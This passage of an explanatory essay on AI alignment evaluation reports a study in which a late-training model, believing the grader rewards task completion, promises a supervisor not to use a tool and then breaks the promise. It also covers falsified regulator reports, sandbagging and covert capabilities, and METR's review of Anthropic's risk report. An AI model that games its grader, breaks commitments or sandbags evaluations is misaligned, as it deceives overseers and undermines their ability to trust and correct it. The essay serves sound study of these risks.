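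Later versions might have been better at absorbing the documents or remembering them during longer reasoning. The gaps between other authorities stayed steady, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. If a model already leans towards the grader and is indifferent between users and leadership, absorbing the documents better would increase only the grader's lead. Højmark and colleagues examined several such alternatives and judged that none adequately explained the change.

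They also tested whether honesty depended on the grader. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, which it then needs to complete its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 runs for each figure.

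| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty (%) | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

A model firmly disposed to keep promises would have broken few in either column, while one that followed the leadership would have broken more in the second. The late version mostly did what the grader favoured in both cases. In one run, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, made the promise and broke it.

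The 9 percent figure also shows how a clean result can mislead. An evaluator who saw only the late version that expected a reward for honesty might consider it fairly trustworthy. But the same model broke its promise nearly nine times in ten when it had a different belief about the grader.

Learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed how often the late version broke its promise from the rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty removed most of the misconduct. We would expect this if the late version already acted as though finishing were what counted. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent in general, so the difference between the two copies is better evidence than either rate alone.

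A second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. Beliefs about the grader made a small difference to the early version of the model and a large one to the late version.

### What the grader gap cannot show

All the evidence for growth during training comes from one training run of one model. Since the versions had no safety training, the results don't show how OpenAI's released o3 would behave, or how much safety training would reduce the tendency. Højmark and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that such training may be less effective on a reward-seeker, because it may teach the model what the grader rewards in particular situations without changing its underlying preferences.

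The method shares a weakness with steering, because it tests an altered model to draw a conclusion about the original. Højmark and colleagues assume that training on millions of words of invented documents changed only the intended beliefs, but they did not broadly compare the models before and after on unrelated tasks. The documents could also have been more believable or appealing for one authority than for another. That would bias the size of a gap, but it would not by itself explain why the gap grew between versions trained on the same documents.

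A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Models that could repeat the implanted facts when asked did not always recall them during a coding task, so a gap near zero might come from forgetting. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. With a new model, they could not be sure whether a null result meant reward-seeking was absent or the recipe needed more work. They also expect more capable models might notice the implanted beliefs and suppress behaviour that would reveal their preferences.

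The gap covers only the authorities that the researchers chose to compare. A model might favour the grader over users and still give more weight to something outside the experiment, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. Most of the tasks were also short programming exercises, very different from the long projects in which misconduct could do the most damage.

Even a large gap only partly identifies the motive. One model may pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, while another pursues it to avoid being modified, which would threaten some other goal. Both would follow the grader in these experiments, but the second would have no reason to continue once approval no longer protected it from modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. To distinguish these motives,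 researchers would have to vary both what the model believes the grader approves of and what it believes that approval leads to.

### Low risk because of limited ability

A developer can argue that a model is safe without settling its motives if the model couldn't cause a catastrophe anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. This claim would hold even for a model with bad motives. The report also claims that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this second claim partly on its alignment tests, so it depends on how much clean results reveal about dispositions.

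METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

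Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic left out of the public one led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

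The reason a risk is low matters because some reasons last longer than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10 percent chance of attempting something catastrophic and a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk is then 1 in 10,000. If a more capable successor has the same motives but a 20 percent chance of success, the risk rises to 1 in 50. If the chance of an attempt were instead 1 in 100,000, the successor's risk would be 1 in 500,000. METR's judgement therefore applies to the models Anthropic had in July and gives little assurance about much more capable ones.

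Evaluators also have to infer inability from test results. A model may fail a test of dangerous skills because it lacks them or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Anthropic acknowledges in its own report that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Evaluators can partly guard against sandbagging by training a model directly on the dangerous task and checking whether its score jumps after a few examples, since a skill the model already has should appear much faster than one it has to learn.
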